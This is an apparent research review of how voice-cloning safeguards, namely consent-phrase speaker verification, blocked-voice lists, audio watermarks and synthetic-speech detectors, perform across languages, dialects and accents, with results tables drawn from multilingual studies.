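Researchers have tested voice comparison in far more languages than the companies offer phrases in. *TidyVoice* (Farhadipour, Marquenie and colleagues, 2026) used Common Voice recordings from more than 212,000 people in 81 languages. The study started with programs that other researchers had trained mainly on YouTube videos. When both recordings were in the same language, the average equal error rate was about 3 per cent, but it was 29.5 per cent in Odia, 26.7 per cent in Czech and 15.4 per cent in Kabyle. The number of speakers doesn't explain these differences, since Odia has tens of millions and Czech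 about ten million.

The researchers then trained the programs further on other speakers of the same 81 languages. The error rate fell to 0.9 per cent in Odia, 1.6 per cent in Czech and 0.4 per cent in Kabyle. Poor performance in a language can therefore be easy to fix once a developer knows about the problem and has recordings. The programs probably improved partly by learning how Common Voice recordings sound, because the larger program's error rate on a standard set of YouTube clips rose from 0.30 to 0.53 per cent. Farhadipour and colleagues also warn that some languages had very few test pairs.

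Comparing voices across languages is harder to study because it requires recordings of the same people speaking at least two languages. The *TidyVoice 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* by Farhadipour and colleagues describes a competition built around such speakers. The training and development recordings cover 40 languages, and the final test adds 38 others. *Simple Language Normalization Wins* (Hosseini-Kivanani, 2026) describes one entry and gives detailed results for the final test.

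The table shows equal error rates for four kinds of comparison. The middle column covers the organisers' system in the 40 familiar languages, and the last column covers Hosseini-Kivanani's system on the part of the final test that contains only unfamiliar languages.

| Languages of the recordings | Familiar languages, organisers' system | Unfamiliar languages, Hosseini-Kivanani's system |
|---|---|---|
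| Same person in one language, different people in two | 0.88% | 9.23% |
| Same person in two languages, different people in two | 1.79% | 8.44% |
| Same person in one language, different people in one | 2.97% | 13.33% |
| Same person in two languages, different people in one | 5.19% | 12.89% |

In the top row, recordings in the same language always come from the same person, so a system could answer correctly by comparing languages alone. In the bottom row, that method would give the wrong answer. The organisers' system made about six times as many errors in the bottom row, which shows that it was partly comparing languages instead of voices.

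A consent check with no phrase in the customer's language resembles the bottom row. An honest Swahili speaker submits a Swahili sample and reads the phrase in English, while a fraudster with a stolen English sample also reads the phrase in English. Microsoft's rule turns this into the easier case in the third row, where nobody switches languages. But the last column suggests that the rule would help little with languages missing from the software's training data, where the error rate was about 13 per cent whether or not the person switched languages.

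The final test had new speakers and recordings as well as new languages, so language may not account for the whole increase. The familiar-language figures may also be too low. Before the competition, Farhadipour and colleagues removed 433 of 4,907 multilingual accounts because a voice-comparison program flagged a change of speaker between languages. Some accounts are shared by several people, but if others belonged to one person whose voice measured very differently in two languages, the researchers removed some of the hardest cases.

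*Disentangling Speaker and Language Effects in Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification for Iberian Languages* (Buitrago and Hernando, 2026) examines how much of the problem comes from language itself. Studies usually test different people in each language, so a language can look difficult because its volunteers happened to have similar voices. Buitrago and Hernando instead tested the same bilingual people in Spanish and in Catalan, Galician, Portuguese or Basque. They measured how far short training in one language fell when the system was used in the other. With the same people in both languages, this shortfall shrank by about 28 to 40 per cent for Catalan, Galician and Portuguese, but grew by 10 per cent for Basque. They conclude that language remains the main cause. However, they deliberately chose a type of system already known to be sensitive to language, so a better one might show a smaller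 effect.

A person's embedding also moved when that person switched from Spanish to another language. It moved most for Portuguese, in a fairly similar direction across speakers. It moved least for Galician, and the directions were almost unrelated across speakers.

Software can remove a shift that many speakers share. Hosseini-Kivanani averaged each multilingual speaker's embeddings in each language, took the differences between languages, and found the 30 directions in which these differences varied most. Deleting those directions from every embedding leaves mostly the voice. In the familiar languages, this reduced the equal error rate from 2.70 to 2.18 per cent, although the correction was calculated from the same speakers it was tested on. In the final test, the error rate on the larger list was 8.40 per cent, compared with 9.06 per cent for the organisers' system. On the list with only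 unfamiliar languages, it was 12.15 per cent, slightly worse than the organisers' 11.59 per cent. A correction learned from well-recorded languages may therefore do little for languages with fewer good recordings.

*Language-Invariant Multilingual Speaker Verification for the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge* (2026) reports that further training on the competition's recordings alone improved a speaker-verification system in familiar languages but made it worse in unfamiliar ones. The paper also found synthetic speech useful for extra training where real recordings are scarce, so voice cloning could help improve the checks that control its use.

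None of these experiments tested a company's actual consent check, which might do better. OpenAI's voice classifier did about as well in other languages as in English, but its task is easier because it compares speech with a few voices that OpenAI chose and recorded.

### One threshold for every language

A consent check has to accept or reject each customer, and the simplest design uses the same threshold for every language. Equal error rates don't show how well a shared threshold works.

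Reuter and Jessen (2025), in *On the influence of language similarity in non-target speaker verification trials*, compared recordings of different people using a widely used program trained mostly on English. Pairs of different women speaking English had an average similarity score of 0.12, compared with 0.24 for French, 0.29 for Russian, 0.39 for Mandarin and 0.40 for Thai. Software trained on little Thai rates different Thai speakers as more alike than different English speakers. The English recordings came from a different collection, which could account for part of the gap, but the scores also differed among the other languages, which all came from a single collection.

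Scores were usually lower when the two people spoke different languages, averaging only 0.09 between an English speaker and a Thai speaker. If the same person's recordings in two languages also score lower than two recordings in one language, a single threshold will wrongly accept more impostors who speak an unfamiliar language and wrongly reject more honest customers who switch languages.

The next table shows how large these errors could become at a threshold of 0.5. The average scores for different people come from Reuter and Jessen. The average scores for the same person are invented, and all scores are assumed to follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.12.

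| Recordings compared | Average score | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, both speaking English | 0.12 | Fewer than 0.1% accepted |
| Two people, both speaking Thai | 0.40 | 20% accepted |
| One person, one language | 0.75 | 2% rejected |
| One person, two languages | 0.60 | 20% rejected |

Raising the threshold would keep out more Thai impostors but also reject more people who switch languages, and lowering it would do the opposite. No single threshold fixes both problems, so the company needs either better embeddings or more than one threshold.

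Setting a separate threshold for each language can work without retraining the software. *Zero-Shot Multi-Lingual Speaker Verification in Clinical Trials* (2024) tested whether voice comparison could catch people who enrol in several medical studies. The models seemed to work well enough across English, German, Danish, Spanish and Arabic, but the researchers used a different threshold for each language and suggest that this may be necessary. Choosing a threshold requires recordings from speakers of that language, though far fewer than training a new model would.

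A consent check has an advantage here because the company knows which phrase, and therefore which language, it asked the customer to read. Wei, He and colleagues (2026), in *AMECxSV*, gave a program the scores from six voice-comparison systems, along with the lengths of the two recordings and whether their languages matched. The information about length and language reduced the equal error rate from 2.15 to 1.85 per cent, and shuffling it between comparisons removed the benefit. With a single system's score, knowing whether the languages matched reduced the rate only from 3.60 to 3.52 per cent.

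Their program could also leave comparisons undecided. When it did this for the least certain fifth, the equal error rate among the rest was 0.10 per cent. A cloning company could send the undecided cases to a person. But if most of them came from speakers of a few small languages, those customers would wait longer, and the reviewer might not know their language.

Better thresholds would not stop a fraudster who plays the consent phrase in a cloned voice. ZONOS3-Mini's clones scored higher for likeness than genuine pairs of recordings, so a check that only compares embeddings would probably accept a good clone in any language where the phrase is clear in the cloned voice. The company would also need to test the consent recording with a synthetic-speech detector.

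### Whose voices are on the list

A blocked-voice list uses the same kind of comparison, but its coverage depends first on whose voices the company has added. On its safety page, ElevenLabs doesn't name these people or say which countries they come from. It updates the list before elections, which should help candidates in the elections it follows, but would not necessarily have helped the Slovak journalist Monika Tódová or Sudan's former president Omar al-Bashir.

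Even a person on a blocked-voice list may be easier to clone in one language than in another. If a company has enrolled a Kenyan minister using speeches in English, and somebody uploads a recording of the minister speaking Swahili, the software has to compare voices across languages, which the TidyVoice systems did less accurately. Adding samples in each language the person speaks in public would reduce the problem.

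Long lists also need a stricter threshold than consent checks do. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 10,000 comparisons, a customer compared with 500 listed voices has about a 5 per cent chance of at least one false match, assuming the comparisons are independent. At one wrong match in 1,000, the chance rises to 39 per cent. A stricter threshold prevents many of these mistakes but lets through more attempts to clone a listed person.

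Reuter and Jessen's scores suggest that a blocked-voice list of American politicians would wrongly block few Thai customers, because the software rarely rates Thai speakers as similar to English speakers. Adding 100 Thai politicians to the list would protect those politicians, but it would probably also block more ordinary Thai speakers by mistake. The company could avoid much of this trade-off by training the comparison software on Thai first.

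OpenAI now also creates voices from written descriptions, with no recording and so no consent check. It tells customers not to ask for an imitation of a named person. A description could still produce a recognisable voice without naming anyone, so comparing the result with protected voices would be useful here too, but OpenAI's instructions do not mention such a comparison.

### Watermarks in different languages

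A typical watermark uses two neural networks. An encoder adds a faint signal suited to the recording, and a decoder later looks for it. The signal often carries a short message of ones and zeros. One version of AudioSeal, an openly available watermark, classifies a recording as watermarked if at least 14 of 16 bits are right, which would happen about 0.2 per cent of the time by random guessing. If the decoder reads unmarked speech as random bits, false alarms will stay near that rate in every language.

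With real speech, language may still matter. *Who Gets Flagged?* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) notes that pitch and the spread of energy across frequencies affect how the encoder hides the signal and how well the decoder recovers it. It suggests that tonal languages such as Vietnamese and Yoruba, where pitch can change a word's meaning, might interact with a watermark differently from English. The paper reviewed seven major watermark tests for text, images, video and audio, and only one reported results by language.

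That test, by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) in *AudioMarkBench*, is still the broadest evidence. They took 20,000 five-second clips from Common Voice, 800 in each of 25 languages, including Basque, Bengali, Georgian, Meadow Mari, Swahili and Tamil. They added three kinds of watermark to these genuine recordings, then altered the watermarked clips with noise, filters, compression and other common edits.

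On unaltered audio, all three watermarks had miss and false-alarm rates below 1 per cent across the whole collection. Differences between languages appeared when Liu and colleagues added noise. AudioSeal's watermark survived unusually well in Georgian. In Esperanto, the decoder missed fewer AudioSeal watermarks than in most languages, but more watermarks from another system, WavMark.

These results do not suggest that watermarks generally work worse in low-resource languages. Georgian did better than many larger languages, and the effect of language varied by watermark. The collection included Thai, Cantonese and Mandarin, which are all tonal, but Liu and colleagues did not single them out as unusual. Some of the differences could be due to chance. With 800 clips and a true miss rate of 10 per cent, the measured rate would usually fall between 8 and 12 per cent, but with 25 languages, one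 or two would probably fall outside that range.

Compression affected watermark detection much more than language did. When Liu and colleagues applied strong MP3 compression followed by EnCodec, a program that compresses audio with a neural network, 95 to 100 per cent of the watermarks became undetectable. Opus, a common format for sending sound over the internet, also removed many watermarks while leaving the audio in good condition. For someone checking a forwarded voice message, how often apps have compressed it is therefore a bigger concern than its language. Liu and colleagues also tried deliberate attacks on the watermarks, but four clips per language were too few to compare languages.

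Newer studies cover fewer languages. *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction* (2026) describes a watermark trained on about 24 hours of speech from one English speaker and tested on other English speakers and on Mandarin speakers. Including other English speakers helps separate the effect of a new voice from the effect of a new language. But Mandarin is only one additional language, and a very widely spoken one, so the results reveal little about other languages.

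*Restorable Multilingual Voice Anonymization via Audio Watermarking* (2026) does report separate results for English, French, German and Spanish after damage to the audio. It uses a 192-bit message and counts a recovery as exact only if every bit is right. This strict measure can make a small gap between languages look large. If errors are independent, a decoder that gets 1 bit in 1,000 wrong in one language recovers about 83 per cent of messages exactly. If it gets 5 in 1,000 wrong in another language, it recovers about 38 per cent. Someone who only wants to know whether a recording is watermarked can tolerate several wrong bits and might see no difference.

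*Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) tested six text watermarks in 11 languages and found cases where a badly set threshold looked like a failure to detect the watermark. Differences between language families accounted for most of the unevenness across languages. Text watermarks depend on word choice, so these results don't transfer to audio, but the same mistake could occur there. An audio watermark that is equally strong in Finnish and English may go undetected more often in Finnish if someone set the threshold using English recordings.

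Meshram and Gubin give no detection rate for Google's SynthID in any language. A breakdown by language would be unusually valuable because the results could apply to speech from Google, OpenAI and ElevenLabs, if each company adds the watermark in a similar way.

SynthID can't detect speech from systems that don't use it, which matters especially for smaller languages. In most of the languages that the free OmniVoice covers, a fraudster would have little reason to use a commercial service that adds a watermark, so a journalist could conclude almost nothing from the absence of one.

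## Do detectors of synthetic speech fail more often in low-resource languages?

Detectors can do far worse in one language than in another, but published tests do not show that low-resource languages are generally harder. In the largest test of such languages, most detectors caught more fakes in them than in better-resourced languages. This result offers limited reassurance because the test contains no genuine speech, and the fakes in low-resource languages may have been easier to catch.

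### From two languages to dozens

For years, researchers compared detectors mainly on ASVspoof, a series of competitions built on English speech, and later also on ADD, a Chinese counterpart that began in 2022. The older tests have become so easy that they no longer separate good detectors from bad ones. *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven detectors, and seven had equal error rates below 2 per cent on ASVspoof 2019.

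Later collections cover far more languages. According to Borodin and colleagues, MLAAD contains speech in 51 languages from 140 generation systems, while SpeechFake covers 46 languages and 40 systems. IndicSynth covers only 12 Indian languages and three systems but has about 4,000 hours of audio. By the 100-hour rule that Borodin and colleagues use, the low-resource languages number 29 in MLAAD, 21 in SpeechFake and 9 in IndicSynth.

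Training a detector on many languages can also introduce errors. Ciobanu, Hiji and colleagues (2025) point out in *XMAD-Bench* that MLAAD contains only fakes, so anyone who trains a detector on it has to find genuine speech elsewhere. If the training data includes fake Maltese but no genuine Maltese, for example, the detector may learn to treat Maltese as a sign of a fake.

### When everything except the language is new

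Ciobanu and colleagues built a dataset with equal numbers of genuine and fake recordings in seven languages to test how well detectors work on unfamiliar material. They trained separate detectors for each language and tested them twice, both times on speakers who were not in the training data. The easier test used the same generators and source of genuine speech as the training data, while the harder test used new ones. In Romanian, for example, the genuine training speech came from volunteers reading sentences for Common Voice, and the genuine speech in the harder test came from speeches in the European Parliament.

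In the easier test, a detector based on the speech model wav2vec 2.0 made almost no errors in any language. The table shows the equal error rate in the harder test for that detector and two others, one based on the transcription program Whisper and one on ResNet-50, a network designed for images.

| Language | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 25.8% | 37.7% | 68.5% |
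| English | 28.8% | 8.4% | 45.5% |
| German | 3.7% | 16.4% | 2.2% |
| Mandarin | 25.4% | 19.0% | 20.5% |
| Romanian | 12.1% | 2.2% | 13.8% |
| Russian | 35.7% | 2.2% | 69.1% |
| Spanish | 4.8% | 8.4% | 4.1% |

Each detector was trained and tested on the same language, so a change of language between training and testing cannot explain these errors. The wav2vec 2.0 detector's equal error rate rose from 0 to 29 per cent even in English, the most researched language.

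The table is a poor guide to which languages are difficult. Russian was the hardest language for wav2vec 2.0 and one of the two easiest for Whisper. Few generators support all seven languages, so Ciobanu and colleagues used different ones in each. The Russian fakes in the harder test all came from one combination of programs, and the genuine recordings from just three speakers. The Arabic recordings came from about 1,500 YouTube videos.

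In a further experiment, the researchers trained detectors on the five other languages and tested them on English and Mandarin. With familiar generators and sources, the wav2vec 2.0 detector had an equal error rate of 0.01 per cent, so moving to a new language made almost no difference. In the harder test, the rate was 11.8 per cent. That is lower than the English and Mandarin figures in the table, possibly because some of the test generators had appeared in the training data for other languages.

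Li and colleagues collected fakes that people had posted on seven social media platforms. The collection has 28 hours of speech by 180 public figures in 14 languages. They counted a clip as fake if the post said it was AI-generated, or if the speech clearly contradicted the person's known views and other sources supported that judgement. All eleven detectors they tested had equal error rates between 40 and 50 per cent, which is close to guessing.

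The researchers gave results by language for three of the detectors, including these:

| Language | AASIST | ML_SSLFG | ALLM4ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 33.7% | 45.0% | 45.8% |
| Chinese | 52.0% | 39.3% | 49.5% |
| French | 16.4% | 80.4% | 43.0% |
| Hebrew | 45.3% | 1.4% | 43.8% |
| Hindi | 37.4% | 42.8% | 46.9% |
| Hungarian | 4.7% | 33.4% | 35.3% |
| Ukrainian | 53.9% | 58.9% | 50.1% |

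The hardest languages differ from one detector to the next. ML_SSLFG was nearly perfect in Hebrew but worse than guessing in French, where it tended to rate genuine speech as more suspicious than fakes. Such extremes may come from a few speakers or clips. English and Chinese make up more than 19 of the 28 hours, while eight of the smaller languages, including French, Hebrew and Hungarian, together have at most about five. Li and colleagues warn that the small samples make results for some languages less reliable.

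ML_SSLFG had an equal error rate of 5 per cent on an older collection of English clips from YouTube, but 45 per cent on the English part of the new one. Language can't explain the difference, since both sets are in English. The cause may be newer generators or the way the platforms compress audio. About 92 per cent of the YouTube clips are genuine, while 86 per cent of those from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, are fake, so a detector that reacts to a platform's processing could do unusually well or badly for reasons unrelated to synthesis.

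### One threshold for 66 languages

The collection by Borodin and colleagues has the widest coverage of low-resource languages, with 2,732 hours of synthetic speech in 66 languages, 45 of them low-resource. They generated it with 24 free text-to-speech programs and tested 11 publicly available detectors on it.

The researchers first ran each detector on six existing test sets, most of them in English, and pooled the results. They set each detector's threshold at the equal-error point, then applied it unchanged to all 66 languages. A bank would be in a similar position if it set up a detector using the recordings it had and later received calls in other languages. Setting a separate threshold for each language would have required labelled genuine and fake recordings in all of them.

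The share of fakes caught varied widely, even when the detector and the generator stayed the same. All the fakes in the next table come from the program Piper, and the columns are four of the detectors.

| Language | aasist3 | df_arena_500 | tcm_add | nes2net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 99.9% | 87.3% | 7.4% | 0.1% |
| Indonesian | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Nepali | 99.9% | 4.7% | 26.9% | 0.1% |
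| Welsh | 0.2% | 12.9% | 92.7% | 97.3% |

Whether fakes are harder to catch in Danish or Welsh depends on the detector. The share of fakes that aasist3 caught was more than 99 percentage points lower in Welsh than in Danish, while the share that nes2net caught was 97 points higher.

These comparisons do not fully isolate language, because the voice changed too. A quirk of Piper's Welsh voice might have caused some of the difference. The paper's figures are also not fully consistent. For the detector ssl_aasist, the paper's list of paired languages gives a gap of 69 points between Danish and Welsh, while its results by language imply 86. Both gaps are very large, though, and a bank using one of these detectors would have the same problem whether the language or the voice caused it.

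#### Low-resource languages did better on average

In Borodin and colleagues' summary, ten of the eleven detectors caught more fakes on average in the 45 low-resource languages than in all 66 languages. The exception, rescapsguard, caught 40.8 per cent in the low-resource languages and 41.3 per cent in all 66. Yet Borodin and colleagues write that several detectors "degrade noticeably under low-resource conditions".

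Comparing the 45 low-resource languages with all 66 understates the difference, because the 66 include the 45. The published averages imply that the ten detectors' catch rates for fakes were 8 to 17 percentage points higher in the low-resource languages than in the other 21. Tcm_add, for example, caught about 51 per cent of fakes in the low-resource languages and 34 per cent in the others.

English was among the harder languages for the detectors. Seven of the eleven caught fewer than 14 per cent of the English fakes, and res2tcn caught fewer than 1 per cent. Among the low-resource languages, eight detectors caught more than 94 per cent of the fakes in Chechen, but five caught fewer than 3 per cent in Icelandic.

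The generators are a likely reason for the overall pattern. Some of the 24 programs, such as eSpeak NG and RHVoice, use older methods without neural networks. Others, such as F5-TTS and CosyVoice, are modern cloning systems that mainly support large languages. If the fakes in small languages came more often from older or simpler programs, they probably contained more obvious traces of synthesis. This is hard to check with the collection, because 45 of its 66 languages have fakes from only one program.

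*Where are we in audio deepfake detection?* (2024), an earlier comparison, reports a similar pattern. A detector based on wav2vec had an error rate of 40.1 per cent in English but no more than 0.1 per cent in Croatian, Latvian and Lithuanian. The English fakes were probably more varied or came from better generators, since the detector is unlikely to have learned more about Latvian than about English.

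If so, the advantage of small languages may not last. Borodin and colleagues did not generate fakes with OmniVoice, which can clone voices in 646 languages. As fraudsters gain access to systems like it, fakes in Chechen may become as hard to detect as those in English.

#### What a test without genuine speech can hide

The collection by Borodin and colleagues contains only fake speech, so, as they acknowledge, it cannot show how often a detector mistakes genuine speech for fake. A program that labelled every recording fake would catch 100 per cent of the fakes in all 66 languages. The researchers left out genuine speech because a detector might distinguish recordings taken from existing collections by their microphones or background noise, and so appear to recognise fakes. A reliable test would need genuine and fake recordings with similar speakers, texts and recording conditions.

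In practice, some detectors label almost everything fake. Li and colleagues trained the same detector design on several datasets and tested each version on their social media clips. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that the version trained on ASVspoof 2019 flagged about 97 per cent of both the fake and the genuine clips. The version trained on the newer ASVspoof 5 flagged only about 4 per cent of the fakes and less than 1 per cent of the genuine clips.

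The ASVspoof 5 version was slightly better at telling genuine speech from fake, with an equal error rate of 43 per cent compared with 49 per cent for the ASVspoof 2019 version. But in a test containing only fakes, the 2019 version would look excellent and the ASVspoof 5 version useless. A high score for aasist3 in Indonesian could therefore mean that it detects fakes in that language, or that it tends to label all Indonesian speech as fake.

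A low accuracy score is also ambiguous, because the detector's threshold may be wrong for the language. In Ciobanu and colleagues' harder test, the Whisper detector had an equal error rate of 2.2 per cent in Romanian, so it would have been right about 98 per cent of the time at the best threshold, but it was right only 76 per cent of the time at the threshold it used. When the researchers added mild noise, the equal error rate more than doubled, but accuracy rose to 81 per cent. The noise made genuine and fake speech harder to tell apart, but presumably also moved the detector's scores to a range where the existing threshold worked better.

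Adjusting a threshold is much easier than building a new detector. But when a detector misses most Icelandic fakes, testers need genuine Icelandic recordings as well as fakes to tell whether it needs a new threshold or cannot recognise those fakes at all.

#### What false alarms do to a call centre

As with content filters, even a modest false alarm rate affects many people. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 calls in English and 10,000 in Swahili. In each language, 100 of the calls are fake, and the detector catches 80 of them.

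| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine calls | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Share of genuine calls flagged | 5% | 20% |
| False alarms | 495 | 1,980 |
| Fakes caught | 80 | 80 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 14% | 4% |

Staff would have to check about 7 flagged calls to find one fake in English, and about 26 in Swahili. Nearly 1,500 more honest callers would face extra questions or a blocked payment in Swahili than in English. After enough false alarms, staff might also start approving flagged Swahili calls without checking them, and the detector would then offer no protection. On a test that used only fakes, the detector would score 80 per cent in both languages.

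### Fifty-eight languages with genuine speech

The detection competition run by Xie and colleagues did include genuine speech. Their data covers 96 languages, and they analysed the 58 that had at least 20 genuine and 20 fake recordings in the final test. They classed the 26 languages with fewer than 100 clips in the competition's training and development data as low-resource, and the 6 with at least 1,000 as high-resource. This definition counts only the competition's data, so a language could be low-resource here but well resourced by Borodin and colleagues' rule.

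Each system's score is its macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for recognising fakes and another for recognising genuine speech, so a system that labels everything fake scores badly. The top five systems averaged 81.66 per cent in low-resource languages, 82.83 in the middle group and 86.83 in high-resource languages. The winning system scored only slightly higher in high-resource languages (91.83 per cent) than in low-resource ones (90.15). The other four scored between 3.5 and 7.5 points higher in the high-resource group.

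Most of the leading systems did somewhat worse in languages with little training data, as many academic researchers expect. But the amount of training data was only weakly related to the scores for individual languages, with a correlation of 0.21 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). With 58 languages, chance would produce a correlation at least that far from zero roughly one time in nine. Some of the scores are also imprecise. In a language with only 20 genuine clips, wrongly flagging one clip changes the false alarm rate by 5 percentage points.

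The winner's results suggest that developers can largely avoid the gap. The winning team balanced its training data across generators, types of compression and other distortions, including replay through loudspeakers. None of the measures Xie and colleagues list targeted particular languages. Making a detector robust to recording conditions may therefore also make it more robust to new languages, although the competition did not test this separately.

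Detection accuracy varied much more across generators and recording sources than across language groups. On average, the top five detectors caught only 73 per cent of the fakes made with a vocoder called BigVGAN, but nearly all the fakes from most other generators. They did even worse on genuine speech from one source, 3D-Speaker, where the best of the five wrongly flagged 20 per cent of recordings and the worst flagged 83 per cent. Even a leading system could therefore have a false alarm rate of 20 per cent, as in the hypothetical bank.

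The mix of generators and sources also differed between languages, which could explain part of the gap between the groups. Macro-F1 is a combined score, so a bank can't tell from it how many genuine Swahili callers one of these systems would flag.

### Distance from the training languages

How different a language is from those in the training data may matter more than how much data exists for it. *Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection* examines this with genuine and fake speech in six Asian languages, grouped by region: Hindi and Tamil (South Asia), Thai and Vietnamese (mainland South-East Asia), and Indonesian and Malay (maritime South-East Asia).

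The researchers measured how far apart the six languages are by comparing embeddings from a program that identifies languages. They then trained simple detectors on one language and tested them on the others, using six pretrained speech models. With every model, errors tended to increase with the distance between the training and test languages.

The model XLS-R had an average equal error rate of 3.3 per cent when the training and test languages came from the same group. The rate was 3.8 per cent when they were split between mainland and maritime South-East Asia, and 11.7 per cent when they were split between South Asia and South-East Asia. Hindi and Tamil belong to unrelated families but have long influenced each other, so regional contact may matter as well as common descent.

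Choosing training languages carefully could therefore help more than adding data. With two training languages from the same group, XLS-R had an average equal error rate of 10.8 per cent on the other four languages. With one from South Asia and one from South-East Asia, the rate was 3.0 per cent. The mixed pair covered both regions, so none of the remaining languages was very different from both training languages.

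The paper's method for removing language differences, which it learns from genuine speech alone, also helped most between distant languages. The average equal error rate across the six models fell from 14.7 to 12.4 per cent for detectors trained on one language, and from 4.1 to 3.7 per cent for those trained on five. Between languages in the same group, the method sometimes increased errors, as with XLS-R, whose rate rose from 3.3 to 4.1 per cent.

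By this account, a detector can do well on a small language that resembles one it was trained on, and poorly on a large language that does not. But linguistic distance does not explain all the results. In *SpeechFake*'s experiments, detectors trained on English and Chinese had particular difficulty with French and Hindi early in training, although French is neither low-resource nor especially distant from English.

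Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, provide some of the best evidence that detection can carry over to new languages. They built a detector on Whisper, a model already trained on speech in many languages, and trained it to recognise fakes in English and Chinese only. Its equal error rate was between 3.9 and 5.7 per cent in Spanish, French, Italian, Japanese and Korean. Its average on three standard test sets was 1.5 per cent, so the new languages may have raised its error rate, but by far less than new conditions did for many of the detectors in other studies. However, all five languages are well resourced, and Whisper was probably trained on a great deal of speech in each.

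*Towards Quantifying and Reducing Language Mismatch Effects in Cross-Lingual Speech Anti-Spoofing* (Liu, Kukanov and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from smaller languages. The researchers made fakes in Catalan, Hausa, Indonesian, Malay and Tamil by converting genuine recordings into other speakers' voices. A detector trained on public English collections had an equal error rate of 33.5 per cent on this material. The rate fell to 5.7 per cent after they added about 480,000 recordings from a private collection to the training data, even though 99.93 per cent of the new recordings were in English.

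More English training data removed most of the detector's errors in Hausa and Tamil. A lack of training data in those two languages was therefore not the main cause. The paper does not describe the private collection in detail, so the improvement could have come from familiar types of fakes, more varied microphones or a larger number of recordings.

Liu and colleagues also tried to add linguistic variety without collecting speech in other languages. They had Google's text-to-speech voices for 78 other languages read English sentences, and added the recordings to the training data as fakes. With the total amount of training data held constant, this reduced the error rate on the five languages from 33.5 to 26.7 per cent. Fakes in 14 English accents did not help. Combining both kinds of fakes lowered the rate to 25.3 per cent, but the same mixture raised the error rate of a detector based on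 another pretrained model, WavLM, from 39 to 48 per cent.

In *Are audio DeepFake detection models polyglots?*, Marek, Kawa and Syga (2025) compared detectors trained only on English with detectors adapted to the target language or to other languages. They found that results varied considerably between languages and concluded that training only on English reduces performance.

### Separating language from generator

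Some studies test detectors on both a new language and new generators or recordings, so the effects can be roughly compared. Liu and colleagues trained seven detectors on English recordings from ASVspoof 2019. The average equal error rate was about 4 per cent on English test recordings from the same collection, 37 per cent on English speech from another collection, WaveFake, and 44 per cent when they added WaveFake's Japanese speech.

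Moving to a new collection in English raised the error rate by about 33 points, and adding Japanese raised it by another 7. Liu and colleagues attribute the 7 points mainly to language because the generators were largely the same. But the genuine Japanese speech comes from a different set of recordings, which may account for some of the increase. Using one threshold for both languages can also raise the error rate if the detector's scores are generally higher in one of them.

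*BabelFake* is better designed for comparing languages, because it recorded about 100 people in each of its five European languages in the same way and used the same generators for all of them. Detectors had to tell genuine videos from fakes, and were scored on a scale where 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect separation. The best detector, SpeechForensics, scored between 77.5 in Italian and 83.8 in Spanish. Its scores varied much more by manipulation method, from 44 to 97.

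An audio-only detector in the same study scored lowest in English (56.8) and highest in Spanish (64.4). Its scores were low partly because many of the fake videos keep the original sound, so they contain no fake audio to detect. *BabelFake* is therefore better evidence about video than about voice cloning, and it includes no low-resource languages. Still, the differences between languages were modest when recording methods and generators were kept similar across them.

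These comparisons and the results from *XMAD-Bench* and the competition support the view that generators and recordings matter more than language, but they do not justify leaving tests in other languages until later. aasist3 catches almost all of Piper's fakes in Danish and almost none in Welsh, so testing it only in Danish would miss the failure. Borodin and colleagues conclude that results depend on particular combinations of language and generator. If they are right, testing many generators in English and then many languages with one generator could miss the worst failures.

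The evidence therefore supports testing each language separately more strongly than it supports expecting detectors to do worse in low-resource languages. Xie and colleagues found that detectors did modestly worse in languages with little training data, while Borodin and colleagues found the opposite in a test that may have favoured small languages. Developers cannot predict from either result how a particular detector will do in Hausa or Welsh. The risk that a detector will label honest speakers' voices as synthetic is even less clear, because the test with the most low-resource languages cannot measure false alarms.

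## Dialects, accents and mixed-language speech

Even when results are reported separately for each language, they can hide a safeguard's failure for some speakers. *VietPrism* (Hoang and Le, 2026) tested a detector whose equal error rate in Vietnamese averaged 17.8 per cent. The rate for speakers of the Southwest dialect was 28.7 per cent, but they accounted for only about 1 in 100 recordings, so they barely affected the average.

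Many tests could not reveal such a gap. Li and colleagues report a single error rate per language for their social media clips. The fairness study in *DeepFense* (2026) compares detectors by audio quality, language and the speaker's gender, but not by accent or dialect.

### How a dialect can defeat a safeguard

Unfamiliar words mainly cause problems for safeguards that depend on meaning. "I want money" is "urid malan" in standard Arabic, "ayiz filus" in Cairo and "bghit flus" in Morocco. A content filter trained on standard Arabic text may miss a scam in either dialect, even if the transcript is correct. A speech model that processes audio directly needs no transcript, but it can still misinterpret a request and give a safe answer only for that reason.

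Detectors and voice-comparison software respond to sounds, which vary by dialect. The Arabic word for "heart" starts with a "q" in the standard language, a catch in the throat in Cairo and a "g" in much of the Gulf. A detector trained on newsreaders' speech might treat an unfamiliar pronunciation as a sign of synthesis. A customer might read the consent phrase in the standard language but supply a voice sample in dialect, which could make the two recordings seem less alike, as switching languages does. Watermarks are probably the least affected, because the decoder looks for a signal added to the audio.

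### English accents, real and synthetic

OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o behaves differently with different accents, using voice samples from 27 English speakers from a wide range of countries. The company's Voice Engine software read written test material aloud in these voices and in three of OpenAI's preset voices. On four tests of knowledge and common sense, the model did slightly but not significantly worse with the 27 voices than with the preset ones. OpenAI also used a set of conversations to compare how consistently the model followed or refused requests, and found no overall variation between voices.

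The test covered only English. Because the words came from written tests, the speakers differed in accent but not in dialect. OpenAI acknowledges that synthetic speech may not represent the intonation, background noise and interruptions of real conversations. It cites the accent test as a check on whether its synthetic inputs were realistic, but that test also used synthetic speech.

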